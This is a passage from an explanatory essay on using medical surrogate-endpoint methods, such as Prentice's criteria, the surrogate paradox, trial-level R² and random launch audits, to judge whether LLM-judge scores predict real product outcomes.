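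The cholesterol case also shows that a surrogate can seldom be judged valid or invalid once and for all, because its validity depends on the kind of treatment. In a later trial, simvastatin lowered cholesterol by 25 per cent and total mortality by 30 per cent. Fleming and DeMets make a similar point about blood pressure, which seemed a reliable surrogate for judging low-dose diuretics but might mislead for a new class of drugs with different side effects.

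Fleming and DeMets admit they can only speculate about which of these explanations accounts for each failure, because even in retrospect nobody fully understands how the diseases and drugs work. That makes a purely statistical test of a surrogate attractive.

### Prentice's criteria

The statistician Ross Prentice proposed such a test in 1989. Write Z for the treatment, with 0 for the old one and 1 for the new one. Under his definition, S is a surrogate for Y if a valid test of whether the treatment affects S is also a valid test of whether it affects Y. Buyse and Molenberghs (1998), in *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments*, state his working criteria as four conditions, where f stands for a probability distribution:

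1. The treatment affects the outcome: f(Y | Z) ≠ f(Y).
2. The treatment affects the surrogate: f(S | Z) ≠ f(S).
3. The surrogate predicts the outcome: f(Y | S) ≠ f(Y).
4. Once S is known, the treatment carries no further information about the outcome: f(Y | S, Z) = f(Y | S).

The fourth condition does most of the work. In general, the chance of a good outcome under a treatment is an average over the values of the surrogate:

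P(Y = 1 | Z) = Σ P(Y = 1 | S = s, Z) × P(S = s | Z)

If the fourth condition holds, Z drops out of the first factor, and the treatment can change the outcome only by changing how often each value of S occurs. For a pass-or-fail surrogate, this gives a simple rule:

change in P(Y = 1) = [P(Y = 1 | S = 1) − P(Y = 1 | S = 0)] × change in P(S = 1)

In the earlier support team example, tickets are resolved 80 per cent of the time after a pass and 50 per cent after a fail. If a new prompt raises the pass rate from 60 to 70 per cent, the rule predicts that resolution will rise by 0.3 × 10 = 3 points, from 68 to 71 per cent. But this assumes that a pass leads to a resolution equally often under both prompts. If only 75 per cent of the new prompt's passing replies lead to a resolution, the overall rate is 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 67.5 per cent, which is slightly lower than before despite the higher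 pass rate.

The fourth condition is demanding because S has to capture the whole effect of the treatment, including side effects nobody has thought of. Buyse and Molenberghs point out that S can be a surrogate for Y only with respect to a particular treatment, unless S and Y are effectively the same measurement.

Verifying it is harder still, because researchers have to show that an effect is absent. Buyse and Molenberghs illustrate the difficulty with a trial of interferon-α in 190 patients with macular degeneration, a disease that gradually destroys sight. They asked whether losing at least two lines on an eye chart at six months could replace losing at least three lines at one year. The two outcomes were closely related, with an odds ratio of about 19. The drug was harmful, raising the odds of loss by a factor of 2.01 at six months and 1.93 at one year. After they adjusted for the six-month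 result, the drug's odds ratio for loss at one year fell to 1.44 and was no longer statistically significant (P = 0.34).

On a casual reading, the surrogate passes all four conditions. But the last test may have come out non-significant only because the trial was small. Freedman and colleagues had proposed a more informative measure in 1992, the proportion of the treatment effect that the surrogate explains:

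PE = 1 − β_S/β

Here β is the effect of the treatment on the outcome (a log odds ratio), and β_S is the same effect after adjustment for S. In the eye trial, PE was 0.45, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.30 to 4.35, so the data were compatible with the surrogate explaining none of the effect or all of it. Even with ten times as many patients and the same pattern of results, the interval would have run from 0.22 to 0.75. A precise estimate of PE also requires a precise estimate of the treatment's effect on the true outcome, and a team that already has that estimate has little need for a surrogate.

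The fourth condition has a problem that more patients would not solve. It compares treated and untreated patients who ended up with the same S, and S comes after treatment. If a drug improves S, a treated patient with a middling value may well be frailer than an untreated patient with the same value. These subsets can therefore differ even though randomisation made the full groups alike at the start. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* reviews this criticism and notes that Prentice's model leaves out common causes of the surrogate and the outcome, and that adjusting for S in the analysis is not the same as controlling it in an experiment.

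### The surrogate paradox

CAST is also the standard example of the surrogate paradox, which Chen, Geng and Jia (2007) define in *Criteria for surrogate end points*. In the paradox, a treatment has a positive effect on the surrogate and the surrogate has a positive effect on the outcome, yet the treatment has a negative effect on the outcome. Knowing the signs of the first two effects is therefore not enough to know the sign of the third. The paper shows that the paradox can occur even with surrogates that satisfy several of the formal definitions in the literature.

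In 2013 the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele described three routes to the paradox. The first is a direct effect, where the treatment harms patients by a path that bypasses the surrogate, as fluoride may have done by making bone brittle. The second is confounding, where a common cause, such as general good health, may raise both S and Y and make S look beneficial even though raising it artificially does harm. The third is non-transitivity, where the treatment raises S in some patients but changes in S affect Y only in others. For example, a drug might raise S in 70 patients for whom S makes no difference and lower it in 30 for whom it is vital. The drug's average effect on S is then positive, and so is the average effect of S on Y, but the drug does harm.

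A constructed example shows how little warning a team might get that a new system is less accurate. Suppose a judge gives 2 points for a correct answer and 1 point for a long one, and length has nothing to do with correctness. The old system is correct on 60 per cent of questions and gives long answers to 20 per cent, so it averages 1.4 points. The new one is correct on 55 per cent and gives long answers to 70 per cent, so it averages 1.8.

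| Score | Kind of answer | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Wrong and short | 32% | 13.5% |
| 1 | Wrong and long | 8% | 31.5% |
| 2 | Correct and short | 48% | 16.5% |
| 3 | Correct and long | 12% | 38.5% |
| Mean score | | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Share correct | | 60% | 55% |

The judge's mean score rises by 0.4 from the old system to the new one, while correctness falls by 5 points. Yet the correlation between score and correctness is 0.93 for the old system's answers and 0.91 for the new one's, which would please most teams that checked the judge against oracle labels.

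The example satisfies all four of Prentice's conditions. The fourth holds because a score of 2 or 3 always means a correct answer and a score of 0 or 1 always means a wrong one, whichever system wrote it. But a comparison of averages also needs the new system to shift the whole distribution of scores upwards, and here it doesn't. The share of answers scoring at least 1 rises from 68 to 86.5 per cent, but the share scoring at least 2 falls from 60 to 55 per cent, and only the step from 1 to 2 changes correctness. This is a form of non-transitivity, in which the new system gains points that don't affect correctness while losing points that do.

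Buyse and Molenberghs had found the same weakness. They proved that the four conditions are necessary and sufficient when the surrogate has two values, but not when it has more. In their counterexample, a treatment moves patients from the middle category of a three-level surrogate into both extremes. The surrogate captures everything relevant, and the treatment clearly changes it, but the final outcome occurs in 56 per cent of patients in both arms.

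The team in the constructed example could still use its judge by counting the answers that score at least 2 instead of averaging the scores. This would not work if correctness and length were worth 1 point each, because a score of 1 could then mean either a short correct answer or a long wrong one. Among answers with a score of 1, 86 per cent of the old system's would be correct, but only 34 per cent of the new system's. The fourth condition would fail, because the meaning of a score would depend on which system wrote the answer. Relabelling the scores would not fix this, because they would no longer distinguish short correct answers from long wrong ones. Real judge scores are probably closer to this second case, because a single rating usually blends several qualities.

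### From one trial to many

If causal pathways are too poorly understood and Prentice's condition is too hard to verify, the alternative is to check whether past treatments that improved the surrogate also improved the outcome.

Buyse and Molenberghs moved towards this approach by separating two relationships that a single correlation blurs together. The separation is easiest to see with several trials. For patients in trial i, write

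S = μ_Si + α_i Z + ε_S

Y = μ_Yi + β_i Z + ε_Y

Here α_i is the effect of that trial's treatment on the surrogate and β_i is its effect on the outcome. The μ terms are the averages without treatment, and the ε terms are each patient's deviations from their group's average. Individual-level association is the correlation between ε_S and ε_Y. A doctor can use it to judge whether a patient who does better than others on the surrogate will probably do better on the outcome too. A regulator deciding on a new drug needs the trial-level association, which is between α_i and β_i. It is usually given as R², the share of the variation in outcome effects that the surrogate effects account for.

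Evidence of an association within individuals is much easier to get than evidence about how treatment effects relate. In the eye-disease trial, the odds ratio between the six-month and one-year results, adjusted for treatment, was 18.5 (confidence interval 8.9 to 38.8), which is strong evidence of individual-level association. The ratio of the two treatment effects, β/α, was 0.94, close to the ideal value of 1, but its interval ran from 0.20 to 3.15. The drug's effect at one year might therefore have been anywhere from a fifth of its effect at six months to three times as large. Each patient adds a data point about the individual-level association, but the whole trial provides only one pair of treatment effects. A single trial also cannot show whether the ratio would be similar for another drug, so later versions of this method pool many trials.

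HIV research in the 1990s used the count of CD4 cells, the immune cells that the virus destroys, as a surrogate for progression to AIDS or death. The individual-level association was well established, as studies had repeatedly linked a falling count to shorter survival. Fleming and DeMets report on 16 major trials, in 8 of which treatment reduced progression to AIDS or death. Treatment significantly improved the CD4 count in 7 of those 8 trials, but also in 6 of the 8 without a clinical benefit. Among the 13 trials with a favourable CD4 result, 7 therefore showed a clinical benefit, which is close to the rate of one half across all 16. Some of the trials without a benefit may have been too short to detect one. Even so, Fleming and DeMets compare the accuracy of predicting clinical benefit from CD4 counts to that of a coin toss.

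Even a fairly high trial-level R² may leave too much uncertainty for a particular decision. Statisticians therefore also calculate the surrogate threshold effect, the smallest effect on the surrogate that would allow a confident prediction of some benefit on the outcome. Suppose that, across past cancer trials, each 10-point increase in the response rate (the percentage of patients whose tumours shrank) was associated with 1 extra month of survival, and that individual trials scattered around this line with a standard deviation of 1.5 months. If the line passes through zero and its slope is known exactly, a 95 per cent prediction interval for the next trial extends about 2.9 months either side of the line. The lower end is above zero only if the new drug raises the response rate by more than 29 points. A 12-point rise would predict 1.2 extra months, with an interval from a loss of 1.7 months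 to a gain of 4.1.

Those figures are invented, but researchers did see a 12-point rise when they added leucovorin to the chemotherapy drug fluorouracil for advanced bowel cancer. In an analysis of almost 1,400 patients that Fleming and DeMets cite, tumours shrank in 23 per cent of patients on the combination and 11 per cent of those on fluorouracil alone, but survival was almost the same in both groups.

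A surrogate can fail Prentice's condition and still predict treatment effects across trials. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* considers a drug that prolongs life through the surrogate but also carries a risk of lethal toxicity. If the toxicity is unrelated to the surrogate, larger improvements in the surrogate can still predict larger improvements in survival. If the toxicity grows with the benefit, the two may cancel, and improving the surrogate may not improve survival. Conversely, every treatment may work entirely through the surrogate, but if raising it helps in one trial and harms in another, a new treatment's effect on the surrogate is a poor guide to its effect on the true outcome. Schultzberg proves that Prentice's condition and trial-level surrogacy are logically independent, so evidence for one cannot replace evidence for the other.

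Trial-level validation relies on a strong assumption that the next treatment resembles the past ones. Someone who used the diuretic trials to judge a new type of blood-pressure drug might still have reached the wrong conclusion, despite the surrogate's excellent record across those trials.

### The surrogate index

Economists have a similar problem with policies whose effects take years to appear. The surrogate index of Athey and colleagues (2019) combines several short-term measures into one prediction of the long-term outcome. In the notation that Landesberg and Narayan use when they adapt the idea to LLM judges, the index is

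f(S, X) ≈ E[Y | S, X]

where S now stands for one or more cheap measures and X for other known characteristics. Researchers estimate f from a dataset that contains both the short-term measures and the eventual outcome. They then apply it to a new experiment where the outcome is not yet available, and take the difference in the average prediction between the two arms as the estimated long-term effect.

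This works only if the experiment is a fair comparison, which randomisation normally ensures. The treatment must also carry no information about Y beyond what S and X contain, which is Prentice's fourth condition applied to a set of measures. Finally, the relationship between S, X and Y must be the same in the older dataset as in the new experiment. An index can fail this last condition even if the treatment has no side effects, for example because customers or patients have changed since the older data were collected.

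The two scoring rules from the constructed example show which prediction errors an index can correct. Under the first rule (2 points for correctness, 1 for length), a straight line fitted to the old system's answers predicts that 77 per cent of the new system's answers will be correct. An index that estimates correctness separately at each score predicts the correct figure, 55 per cent. Under the second rule (1 point each), this index predicts 80 per cent, because it still gives answers that score 1 the old system's 86 per cent chance of being correct. Including length in X lets the index distinguish a short correct answer from a long wrong one, and the prediction returns to 55 per cent.

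So extra measures can restore a condition that a single score violates. This works here because only length distorts the score and the old system produced enough answers of all four kinds to learn from. If the new system also sounded more confident, and confidence raised the score, an index that adjusted only for length would be wrong. Adding measures makes the fourth condition more plausible but can't prove it. A more convincing check is to predict the long-term effects of finished experiments from their early data alone, then compare the predictions with what happened.

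### Where the medical analogy stops fitting

Lowering a patient's blood pressure may itself prevent a stroke, whereas a judge's score measures the response without affecting whether the customer's problem stays resolved.

Much of the medical vocabulary therefore fits LLM judges badly. In medicine, Freedman's proportion explained is easily read causally, as the share of a drug's benefit that passes through the surrogate. None of a new prompt's benefit can pass through a judge's score, because customers never see the score. No judge can meet Fleming and DeMets's ideal, in which the surrogate lies on the only pathway to the outcome. Judge scores normally lie off the causal pathway, which is the first kind of failure Fleming and DeMets describe.

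None of this affects the prediction problem. Without its causal language, Prentice's fourth condition requires that two responses with the same score have the same expected outcome, even if different systems wrote them. A judge that favours one system's style violates this condition, just as a drug with a hidden side effect does. Landesberg and Narayan's method requires only that the average prediction error under the new system be zero. This weaker condition is enough to estimate the system's overall quality, but it allows errors to cancel. For example, the index could overrate replies about refunds and underrate replies about passwords, and a team that later used it to evaluate refund replies alone would overestimate their quality.

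The support team can check for side effects more easily than a drug developer can. A drug can harm organs that nobody thought to monitor, whereas a new prompt affects customers mostly through text that the team can read. There are exceptions, such as slower replies, but many of the side effects that a judge misses are visible in the transcripts. However, the team has a harder measurement problem. A blood-pressure cuff should give the same reading at the same pressure, whichever drug the patient took. A judge reads the treatment itself, so a change of wording can move the score without changing the quality that the score is supposed to measure.

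The approaches also differ in the data they need. Prentice's condition requires S and Y to be measured on the same tickets, which ordinary offline evaluation does not do. Trial-level association needs only the effect of each past change on the score and on the outcome. A drug developer may have a handful of comparable trials, while a large online product may have run hundreds of A/B tests.

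## Whether a better score predicts a better outcome

A company that has A/B-tested many versions of its support agent can look up how much each version changed the pass rate and the resolution rate. Schultzberg treats each pair of changes as one data point, so his unit of analysis is the intervention, such as a prompt revision, a change to retrieval or a model swap. Each intervention has a true effect on reply quality, τ_S, and a true effect on the online outcome, τ_Y, which a large enough A/B test would reveal. A team that wants to ship without a test needs to know how likely τ_Y is to be zero or negative, given the observed change in score.

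### Four levels of validity

Schultzberg distinguishes this question from three others that teams often answer instead.

| Level | Unit | Usual evidence | What the support team would learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output-level | One reply | Judge and staff mark the same replies | Whether the judge reads a reply as staff do |
| Cross-system | One system | A benchmark ranking compared with human preferences | Whether the judge orders different agents as people do |
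| Unit-level | One customer in an A/B test | S and Y for the same customer | Whether the score captures everything the new prompt does to the outcome |
| Trial-level | One intervention | Many past pairs of effects | Whether changes that raise the score tend to raise resolution |

Most validation of judges covers the first two levels, but a shipping decision depends on the fourth. The unit-level question is whether Prentice's condition holds, which is logically independent of the trial-level question. Two small examples from Schultzberg's proof show why.

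In the first case, every intervention raises the score by 1 or 2 points, and a customer's outcome depends on the intervention only through the score. Prentice's condition therefore holds for every intervention. But half the interventions raise the outcome by 1 point and half lower it by 1 point, and the size of the score gain is unrelated to the direction of the change. A team that sees the score rise by 2 points still has a 50 per cent chance of having lowered the outcome.

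In the second case, every intervention changes the average score and the average outcome by the same amount, so the effect on the score perfectly predicts the effect on the outcome. But each individual customer's score is noisy. If two customers have the same score and only one got the improved prompt, that customer can still expect a better outcome, because the individual score doesn't fully reflect the improvement. Prentice's condition therefore fails for every intervention, but this doesn't matter when deciding whether to ship, because the noise averages out over many customers.

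Even a judge that marks every reply correctly can predict the online effect badly. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) notes that an offline benchmark tests both models on the same fixed prompts, whereas users in an A/B test respond to the model, so the model partly determines the messages it receives. For example, a new support prompt that asks for an order number at the start might get fuller messages from some customers and drive others away, but a score on last month's tickets would reflect neither effect.

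### Why the relation looks weaker than it is

Suppose the team now plots its past interventions, with the change in score on one axis and the change in resolution on the other. Each point contains two errors, because the evaluation used a limited number of tasks and the A/B test a limited number of customers. If the two used separate samples, the errors should be unrelated to each other. They then leave the covariance between the two effects unchanged but add to both variances, which lowers the squared correlation:

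observed R² = κ_S × κ_Y × true R²

κ_S = Var(τ_S) / (Var(τ_S) + error variance of the score effect)

κ_Y is the same ratio for the outcome. In Schultzberg's running example, the true effects on the score have a standard deviation of 2 points and the evaluation has a standard error of 1 point, so κ_S = 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. The true effects on resolution have a standard deviation of only 0.3 points, and the A/B tests have a standard error of 0.3 points too, so κ_Y = 0.09/(0.09 + 0.09) = 0.5. If the true R² is 0.6, the team's plot will show 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24. A team that took this figure at face value might give up on a useful judge.

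Subtracting the known error variances before calculating the correlation reduces the bias caused by noise. In simulations with 200 past interventions, a true R² of 0.5, and equal noise and signal variance in both the score and the outcome, the uncorrected R² estimate was too low by 0.37 on average. The corrected estimate was too high by 0.03 on average, though individual estimates were typically off by about 0.17.

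The correction can also make a judge look better than it is. If the team scores the same sessions that the A/B test measures, the two errors may be correlated, and a correlation of 0.3 raises the estimated R² in the running example from 0.60 to 0.86. A launch log can also be misleading if the team tested only changes that had passed an earlier offline check. The check narrows the range of score effects, so subtracting the full noise can leave a denominator close to zero. In one of Schultzberg's examples, the estimate is 1 when the true value is again 0.6. Many companies' logs probably have this problem, since few teams run live tests of changes that look bad offline.

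### Ship, test or kill

To turn the relation into a decision, Schultzberg assumes that the true effects follow a joint normal distribution. The average intervention in his example raises the score by 0.5 points and resolution by 0.05 points. For an observed score change of x points, the expected change in resolution is then about

0.05 + 0.093 × (x − 0.5)

and the true effect varies around this with a standard deviation of about 0.22 points. A 2-point rise in the score predicts a 0.19-point rise in resolution, but leaves a 19 per cent chance that resolution does not rise at all. That is better than the 43 per cent chance for an intervention about which the team knows nothing, though many teams would still want a test.

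If the team accepts a 10 per cent risk of a wrong decision, the rule is to ship when the score rises by at least 2.94 points, kill the change when the score falls by at least 3.02 points, and run an A/B test for anything in between. This settles few decisions. About 14 per cent of interventions ship and 6 per cent are killed, which leaves 80 per cent to test. The share depends on how well score effects predict outcome effects:

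| True R² | Score gain needed to ship | Ship | Kill | Still need an A/B test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.84 points | 3% | under 1% | 97% |
| 0.6 | 2.94 points | 14% | 6% | 80% |
| 0.9 | 1.85 points | 27% | 16% | 57% |

Even with an R² of 0.9, which would be remarkable for a product metric, the team would still test more than half its changes. At an R² of 0.6, halving the evaluation's standard error helps somewhat, lowering the shipping threshold to 2.36 points, while doubling it raises the threshold to 5.18. Data from more past interventions can't make up for a noisy score on the new one.

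The 10 per cent risk applies to a change that scores exactly at the threshold of 2.94 points. Most shipped changes score some way above it, so only about 5 per cent of them fail to help. But people who know the threshold tend to keep revising a prompt until it just passes, which shrinks this margin.

A real team also has to estimate the relation between score and outcome from its own history. With a 5 per cent target and 100 past interventions, one in five simulated histories produced a rule that exceeded the target. With 400 interventions, 6 per cent did, but few teams have run 400 comparable experiments. The assumption of normality also matters. When one intervention in five came from a hidden group in which the relation was weaker, 26 per cent of the shipped changes failed to help, although the rule was supposed to limit this to 10 per cent.

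### A judge that errs more on one system

The analysis so far assumes that the score contains only random error. A judge also makes systematic mistakes, and these matter if they affect the two versions of the agent differently.

Sensitivity is the share of correct replies that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of incorrect replies that it fails. Suppose these are 90 and 95 per cent under both prompts. The change in the pass rate is then the true change in the share of correct replies multiplied by 0.90 + 0.95 − 1 = 0.85, so a gain of 2.0 points appears as 1.7. Because every effect shrinks by the same factor, no sign changes and R² stays the same. Some variation in the factor between interventions would lower R² only slightly. If the factor averaged 0.85 with a standard deviation of 0.2, unrelated to the interventions' effects, the example's R² would fall from 0.60 to 0.57.

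Now suppose the judge is slightly worse at recognising correct replies in the new prompt's style, with a sensitivity of 87 per cent instead of 90. The new prompt raises the true share of correct replies from 63 to 65 per cent. The pass rates are:

Old prompt: 0.90 × 63 + 0.05 × 37 = 58.55 per cent

New prompt: 0.87 × 65 + 0.05 × 35 = 58.30 per cent

A true gain of 2.0 points appears as a loss of 0.25. The judge is still accurate by ordinary standards, and a check against staff labels would probably not reveal anything unusual if it mixed replies from both prompts.

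Adding tasks reduces random error but doesn't correct the wrong answer. With 1,000 independent tasks per prompt, the difference in measured pass rates has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so it is almost equally likely to be positive or negative. With a million tasks per prompt, the standard error is 0.07 points, and the measured pass rate will almost certainly fall.

If the team knows only that the judge's sensitivity and specificity differ by at most 3 points between the prompts, the true effect could be anywhere between a loss of 3.8 points and a gain of 3.2. Staff can narrow this range by labelling replies from both prompts, but they would need about 900 correct replies from each prompt for a 3-point difference in sensitivity to be even twice its standard error. That means labelling roughly 1,400 replies per prompt. So this check makes most sense for interventions that greatly change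 the output's style, such as a swap to a model from the judge's own family, where self-preference could push the score the other way.

### Which past changes count as comparable

The rule assumes that the next intervention comes from the same population as the past ones. Pooling different types of intervention, as teams with little data will be tempted to do, can create a correlation that exists within none of the types. Suppose one type lowers both the score and the outcome by 3 points on average, and another raises both by 3. Within each type, the effects on the score and on the outcome each have a standard deviation of 1 and are unrelated to each other. The R² is then 0 within each type but 0.81 when the two are pooled. The score distinguishes the two types, which the team could have done without a judge, but it is useless for choosing between two interventions of the same type.

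Schultzberg also simulated a mixture of changes resembling a real launch log. The R² was 0.72 for prompt tweaks and 0.02 for model swaps, but 0.27 when pooled. When he applied the pooled rule to the model swaps with a 5 per cent target, 10.6 per cent of the swaps shipped failed to help. A rule fitted to the swaps alone would have required a score gain of 13.5 points, so in practice every swap would have gone to an A/B test. He therefore wants teams to define their classes of intervention before looking at how scores relate to outcomes. This is good advice, but it leaves each class with only its share of an already small launch history.

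### The Upworthy headlines

Schultzberg's public test of the method uses the Upworthy headline experiments. GPT-4o-mini rated the headlines for clarity on a scale from 0 to 100, and its ratings had almost no relation to clicks. Reliability was 0.93 for the ratings (κ_S) and 0.74 for clicks (κ_Y), so noise could have reduced the observed R² by only about a third. After correction for noise, R² was 0.023.

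Because the relation was this weak, the fitted rule required a gain of 134 points before shipping. The scale has only 100 points, so nothing shipped and every headline went to an A/B test. Schultzberg also divided the headlines into ten classes by the kind of change, but found no relation he could distinguish from zero in any class. The highest R² was 0.15, and each class had only 9 to 27 interventions.

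This result doesn't show that LLM judges in general can't predict outcomes, because the rubric measured clarity and the outcome was clicks. The rubric even favoured headlines that did not withhold the point to force a click, so higher-scoring headlines might be expected to get fewer clicks. A judge asked which headline more people would open might have done much better. The rule still worked as intended, since it prevented anything from shipping on an uninformative score.

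### What studies of real outcomes have found

Few published studies compare changes in judge scores with changes in observed outcomes across many interventions, and most of them come from companies studying their own products.

*Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*, from the bank Nubank, is the study closest to the running example. Nubank launched ten variants of an agent that answers questions about card deliveries. It plotted each variant's change in judged failure rate against its change in net promoter score, a measure of how willing customers are to recommend the service. Two variants lowered the judged failure rate by about 20 to 25 points and raised the net promoter score by 37. Another barely changed either measure. The paper calls this a strong correlation and concludes that better offline scores reliably predict better results in production.

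The pattern is encouraging, but the conclusion is too strong. The text reports no correlation coefficient and no correction for noise, and the team had already used the judge's scores to discard unpromising variants. Later variants also built on earlier ones, so the data points are far from independent. The biggest problem is that the baseline could only search a knowledge base or transfer the customer to a person, while later variants could track a delivery and reissue a card. A judge that can distinguish between those agents may not help in choosing between two wordings of the same prompt.

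The relation between judged failures and outcomes also varied a lot across Nubank's products. Its debt-management agent gained 40 points on the promoter score while judged failures fell by only 3.5 points. At the card agent's ratio, that fall would have predicted a gain of about 6 points. For another agent, which explains products, judged failures fell but the self-service rate also dropped, by 1.5 points. The paper attributes that drop to failed requests to the language model. If that is right, customers left for a reason that a judge reading finished replies could not have seen.

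Li, Nath and colleagues (2026) provide the largest body of evidence in *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, which covers 489 comparisons from 27 randomised experiments on Meta's conversational assistant. Their score comes from a language model trained to predict whether a user will return within six hours, so it is a learned classifier, not a prompted judge. They combined it with three other facts known before launch, including whether the new model belonged to a higher or lower capability tier than the old one, then froze the formula and tested it on later experiments. The outcome was user engagement over seven days. F1, in the table below, runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of predicted effects that were correct with the share of real effects that the method detected.

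| Comparisons in the final test | F1, raw classifier score | F1, combined formula | Wrong direction, raw score | Wrong direction, formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models from different tiers (35) | 3.0 | 97.1 | 31 | 0 |
| Models from the same tier (78) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 0 | 0 |

When the two models came from different tiers, the raw score almost always pointed in the wrong direction, as it had for all 22 such comparisons in an earlier batch. The formula corrected this because it included the tier, which alone was enough to get nearly every direction right in that earlier batch. Most prompt changes fall within a tier, where the formula's advantage over the raw score was too small to establish. The overall F1 of 81.1 is therefore an example of the pooling problem, because it combines the two groups and describes neither. Much of it comes from the tier, which can be known without evaluating the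 assistant's answers.

Li and colleagues also tested five other evaluators that teams at Meta were using, some of them LLM judges and others rule-based checkers. On a shared set of 157 comparisons, these had F1 values from 0 to 46.7, compared with 72.4 for a calibrated version of the classifier. The figures for the best two are approximate because Li and colleagues had to reconstruct them from screenshots. Even so, it is striking that a large company relied on evaluators that predicted its experiments so poorly. The evaluators may have measured qualities other than engagement, in which case the objection to the Upworthy test applies here too. Engagement is also a debatable target, since a customer who comes back to a support agent within six hours usually counts as a failure.

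Researchers can also ask a judge to predict the winner of an experiment directly. Dooskin (2026), in *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, gave Gemini 3 Flash screenshots of both versions of a web page from each of 330 real A/B tests and asked which version had won. The kappa between its answers and the actual results was 0.14. On the tests with a statistically significant winner, it was 0.11, with an interval that included zero. A more expensive model did no better. Dooskin works for Squoosh, which sells this kind of screening, so the largely negative result went against his commercial interest.

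Raw accuracy would have hidden the failure. The new page won 76 per cent of the decisive tests in the collection, so a rule that always picked the new page would have been right 76 per cent of the time. Agreement between judges would have hidden it too. Judges with different models or prompts had a kappa of 0.74 to 0.88 with one another but only about 0.2 with the outcomes. Fifteen human experts also agreed moderately with each other (0.53) but predicted the results no better than chance. The experts and the LLM judges may well share the same beliefs about what makes a good web page.

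Dooskin found a better result when the judge answered only if most of its repeated votes agreed. The judge then gave a verdict on about half the tests, with a kappa of 0.31 on the significant ones. But this threshold was one of four tried on the same data. In a separate test on new experiments, which required the stricter standard of unanimous votes, kappa was −0.10 on 33 verdicts. This sample is too small to rule out a real ability, but the result doesn't support one.

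The most favourable figures come from *A/B Agent* (2026), a system that proposes strategies for industrial A/B tests. An independent LLM judge's overall scores for the strategies correlated at 0.67 with their online results, and its scores for correctness alone correlated at 0.74. When a strategy that helped was paired at random with one that hurt, the helpful one had the higher overall score about 87 per cent of the time. The two correlations correspond to R² values of 0.45 and 0.55, not far below the 0.6 in Schultzberg's running example. Under his assumptions, more than 80 per cent of decisions would still need an experiment even with an R² of 0.6.

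Two further studies involve both judge scores and real outcomes, but do not test whether an intervention's effect on the score predicts its effect on the outcome. In *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a judge to score 60 sales conversations conducted by human staff of a Chinese matchmaking platform, 25 of which had ended in a purchase. The overall score correlated with purchase at only 0.27. The correlations were higher for finding out the customer's needs (0.37) and for pacing (0.35), and near zero for remembering earlier parts of the conversation (0.02). These correlations are across conversations and do not measure the effect of any intervention. A customer who arrives ready to pay may make any salesperson look well paced, so training staff to score higher on pacing might not increase sales.

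An earlier pilot by the same team shows that mixing data from human and AI sellers can reverse a result. Across its 14 conversations, those that ended without a sale had a higher average score than those that ended with one. Humans made all three sales, while the AI sellers scored well on memory. The reversal disappeared in the larger, human-only sample.

A more common practice is to test only output that the judge has approved. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026), which calls agreement between judge and humans necessary but not sufficient for users to benefit, reports a five-week A/B test on tens of millions of members of a viewing service. Showing explanations that had met the judge's standard led to a 0.3 per cent increase in the number of sessions in which people found something to watch. This is good evidence that the explanations helped,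 but it provides little evidence about whether a higher judge score predicts a better outcome, because the comparison group saw no explanations and the test did not compare explanations with different scores.

The results suggest that scores predict outcomes best when the versions differ greatly, as Nubank's did, and much less reliably for the small changes that teams make every week. There are too few studies to be confident of this.

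### What the team stops seeing after it ships

Suppose a team has an unusually good judge, a long history of experiments and a rule that works. Under the rule, it runs A/B tests only on changes that move the score by between −3.02 and +2.94 points. It ships changes above that range and drops those below it based on the score alone, so it no longer measures how those changes affect resolution.

The score could then stop predicting the outcome without any sign of this in the data. For instance, staff might learn that replies which restate the policy at length pass the judge more often, and large score gains might stop leading to more resolutions. Schultzberg proves that the team's remaining A/B tests are fully consistent with any rate of harmful launches, from none to all of them, so no analysis of those tests can rule out a high rate.

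He simulated a milder version, in which true score gains beyond 2 points begin to reduce the benefit to users. In each period, the simulated team considers 150 changes and, after the break, ships about 19 of them. Of those shipped, 31 per cent fail to help, though the promised maximum was 10 per cent. Some of the affected changes reach an A/B test because the score is noisy, but a statistical monitor on the tested changes detected the problem in only 1.7 per cent of runs.

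The remedy is to run experiments on a random fraction of the changes that would otherwise have shipped untested. These audits have to be random, because if staff audit only the launches they are worried about, the results won't represent the rest. In the running example, audited launches should raise resolution by 0.38 points on average, so a series of results well below that is a warning. With 40 per cent of launches audited, the monitor detected the simulated break in 96 per cent of simulation runs, typically three or four periods after it began, and the number of harmful launches after the break fell from 59 to 23 per run. Auditing some of the rejected changes would similarly show whether the rule had begun to reject good ones.

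The team can audit a launch without delaying it by shipping the change to most customers and keeping a small group on the old version for comparison. Audits do offset some of the savings. In the running example, the rule spares the team about 29 of every 150 experiments, and auditing 40 per cent of the launches adds back about 8 of those. Auditing fewer launches would save more experiments but take longer to reveal a problem, and Schultzberg leaves the best rate as an open question. If a team ships very few changes on scores alone, audits may accumulate so slowly that testing every change is simpler.

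## Calibrating scores to outcomes and testing whether the calibration holds

The labels from a random audit can reveal that a score has stopped working. They also show how far off the scores are on average, so the team can use them to correct the scores. Suppose for now that Y is a senior support worker's verdict on whether a reply is correct under policy, which the team can collect before launch.

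### Correcting a pass rate for the judge's error rates

Epidemiologists often have to estimate how common a disease is from a screening test that makes mistakes. Rogan and Gladen published a standard correction in 1978, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to judges that give pass-or-fail verdicts. If θ is the true share of correct replies, a pass comes either from a correct reply that the judge recognised or from an incorrect one that it missed:

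pass rate = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the corrected estimate:

θ = (pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The support team's judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. If it passes 60.25 per cent of the new prompt's replies, the correction gives (0.6025 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.85 = 0.65, so about 65 per cent of the replies are correct.

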